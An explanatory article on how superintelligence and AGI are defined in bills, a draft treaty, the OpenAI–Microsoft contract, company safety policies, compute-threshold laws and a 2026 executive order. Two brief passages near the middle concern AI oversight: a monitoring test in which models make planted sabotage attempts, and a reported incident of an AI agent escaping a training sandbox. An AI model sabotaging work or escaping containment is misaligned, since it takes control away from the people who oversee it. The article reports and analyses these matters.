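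This wording leaves much the same details unspecified as Bostrom's definition, and using it for a ban adds a timing problem. The statement would prohibit developing the system, but testers can compare a system with people only once it exists. An inspector would have to predict during a training run whether the finished system will outperform all humans. A company could also comply with the wording while building a system that far surpasses everyone at hacking and AI research, as long as the system stayed mediocre at enough other things.

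Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it. If an approved institution built it first, he argued, that institution would hold a dangerous amount of power.

The complaint about vagueness seems weaker than it first appears, because a petition states an aim and leaves the drafting to legislators. The second objection is harder to answer. Engineers argue for the safety of a new reactor before they switch it on, but they rely on a well-tested theory of how reactors behave, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. Researchers could test safety methods on weaker AI systems, though the results might not carry over to much stronger ones. Supporters of the ban can accept all this and reply that if nobody can show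 superintelligence is safe without building it, that is a reason not to build it.

### Definitions in a bill and a draft treaty

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all these characteristics.

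"Matches or exceeds" requires no margin, and "most" allows many exceptions, so on ability alone the bill's superintelligence is roughly what most people call AGI. The part about escaping control does more to distinguish it from an ordinary office assistant. Developers would have to comply if they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, whether or not the model met the definition. The Department of Energy would test such models, and a developer that released one without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

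A draft treaty from MIRI defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unlike Good's definition, this includes an AI that has that ability but lacks an ordinary human skill such as cooking. However, no test short of a catastrophe could show conclusively that an AI meets the definition.

The draft therefore also relies on training compute. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor those above 10²². Companies have already trained many models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none has come close to destroying humanity, so MIRI is knowingly accepting a limit that would block many models that don't pose that danger. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that failing to block a single dangerous model would kill everyone, but people who don't think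 so would be giving up a lot by accepting the same limit.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on whether AI had surpassed people. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes this as a rather vague clause that only OpenAI could trigger.

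In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, defining AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This test would be easier to apply than a comparison with human workers. But a system that only placed advertisements might earn enough to pass it without being general, and a general system might fail because competition kept prices low.

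In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison, who has collected the clause's successive wordings, quotes terms under which Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before then, it would have to stay within limits on computing power, so this contract too used a stand-in for AGI.

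The panel was an improvement because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft would lose valuable rights if the panel approved a declaration while the system still couldn't do most jobs, and OpenAI would go on paying after it had met the definition if approval came too late. The experts would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" includes, and whether a system that does 60 percent of an accountant's tasks has outperformed the accountant.

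In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been reached, were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI clause, which they had never had to use. OpenAI (2026) presented the amended agreement as a way to give both companies "long-term clarity". OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, whatever happens to the technology, so both companies know when they will stop. When Greg Brockman said five months after the amendment that he thought AGI had arrived, no rights under the contract depended on whether he was right.

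### A limit that moves

OpenAI returned to comparisons with people on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, set out two principles they want AI companies to share, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold.

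The proposal includes no numerical limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a fair description of the two principles, because a company could endorse both without changing anything it does.

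According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. The second condition is odd because people become more able partly by using AI. If the limit is a system twice as good as the best human teams, and working with AI makes those teams 50 percent better, the limit also rises by 50 percent, even though the system is no safer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the humans in their comparison to the technology available in 2010.

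Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, although no perplexity score marks human level. They are more definite that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is easier to turn into a test. If a monitoring team catches 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts by one model but only 60 by its successor, a company has a reason to stop without having to decide how intelligent either model is.

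In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The pause, which had nothing to do with a score, came "at a real competitive cost", so OpenAI wants rules that also bind its competitors.

### Dangerous abilities in company policies

Leading AI companies already have safety policies that set thresholds for particular abilities. The table paraphrases thresholds that three of them published in 2025. (Anthropic and OpenAI also set higher ones, which call for stronger safeguards.)

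| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cybersecurity | No formal threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
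| AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

The thresholds in the last row still compare AI with humans, but only at one kind of work, and each company chose a different group of people for the comparison. Replacing one beginner is much easier than replacing any team at Google, so a system could pass Anthropic's threshold long before Google DeepMind's.

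OpenAI's dates matter for the same reason as the 2010 date in Genewein and colleagues' definition. If testers compared each new model with people who already had the previous one, the added help might look small each time. A series of models could then enable novices to make a weapon without any single model giving them "meaningful" help.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the thresholds in the table needs adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches the higher level, called "critical", it needs them even during development. For AI research, one sign of the critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, several generations might already have passed. The policy therefore also counts a superhuman AI research scientist as an earlier sign, but it is again difficult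 to decide when a system is superhuman.

Developers usually run the tests and decide what the results show, often with help from outside organizations. The US government is becoming more involved. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the order also provides for classified benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret prevents companies from training their models on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking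 their quality.

### From wording to consequence

Anthropic's 2025 policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must apply a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 to any model that meets this threshold.

Testers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they test this with substitutes. One of those used for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was a planning exercise. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Plans from the internet-only group earned an average of 25 percent of the available marks, while those from the group with access to the model earned 63 percent, about two and a half times as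 much.

Each average was uncertain by about 13 points. If the true figures were 38 and 50 percent, the model improved the plans by a factor of only 1.3, but if they were 12 and 76 percent, the factor was more than six. Even an exact result would have been hard to interpret, because turning a good written plan into a weapon still takes laboratory skills that are difficult to learn from text. On the other hand, a determined attacker might spend months with the model rather than two days.

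Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it did not conclude that the model had done so. When doubt is a reason to apply safeguards, a noisy test leads to unnecessary safeguards more often than to missing ones.

The safeguards included automatic filters that checked users' requests and the model's answers for help with such weapons. Anthropic also made the model harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold it. A false alarm therefore did moderate harm, mainly by adding engineering work and blocking legitimate biology questions. If the consequence had been a ban on the model, Anthropic would have had a much stronger incentive to interpret the doubtful results the other way.

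The threshold for AI research proved harder to test. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. People who work with a model every day are well placed to judge this, but these employees were not independent, since their company wanted to release the model.

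Companies can also rewrite their own policies. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy committed it to holding back a model that crossed a threshold until the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment, under which its willingness to delay depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. It reasoned that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. That may be true, but the same test result can now lead to different actions depending on what other companies are doing.

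### Training compute and revenue

A law that applies to every developer needs a test that a regulator can check without first settling what a model can do. Training compute is attractive because developers plan it in advance and keep records of it. For most language models, it is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion of them and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations.

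| Law | Compute | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No test | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

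Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act therefore compares models with other models, not with people. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

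That power is useful because the threshold can miss capable models and include weaker ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek soon used it to build the reasoning model R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Llama 3.1 is well above the threshold, although many smaller models have since outperformed it.

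A fixed compute threshold tracks ability less well as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 takes about 10²⁴ in 2026. The threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models, while covering more old ones that no longer stand out. Raising it would exclude the old models but miss even more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

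The revenue test in the American laws protects universities and small companies from the full burden, but revenue doesn't measure what a company has built. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could pay for that. Under SB 53 it would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic information about its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

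These laws use the stand-in to decide which companies must assess their models, not whether a model is dangerous. Under SB 53, companies that meet the compute and revenue tests must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to recognise capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is probably the best use for a stand-in, since a false alarm leads to some testing and paperwork rather than the loss of a product. But each company still writes its own thresholds, and a developer below the cutoff may never look for dangerous abilities.

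### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

None of these laws depends on the word "superintelligence", so they are unaffected by the new official meaning President Trump gave it on 29 September 2026. His executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term for something else.

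The order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The definition includes no reference group or margin and does not require breadth, so spam filters and programs that suggest films on streaming services qualify as SI.

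The order's stated reason for the change is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. This compares AI with 1950s expectations instead of human abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the only consultation was an online poll, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

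The executive order has little legal effect for now. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. It warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise expects that organizations will have to manage two vocabularies that may describe the same systems in some settings but not in others. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

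Federal agencies have been changing "AI" to "super intelligence" on their old pages. An introduction to AI that NASA first published in 2024 is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen), and a NIST topic page from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*. Giella found other pages that mix the terms. The State Department describes one programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but later uses "AI" four times. People who search federal websites for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will now find many results about ordinary software.

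On the day of the order, technology companies signed a separate accord at the White House. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls it the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the signatories. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. That fits the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach the same day.

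The new name causes more trouble for anyone who wants to restrict superintelligence. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban it. Under the executive order's definition, that ban would cover even spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that were close to, or had reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was using the older meaning but didn't specify how high the bar is.

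The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact. If Congress adopts a definition as broad as the order's, a bill against superintelligence in the older sense will have to define the term separately or use a different word.
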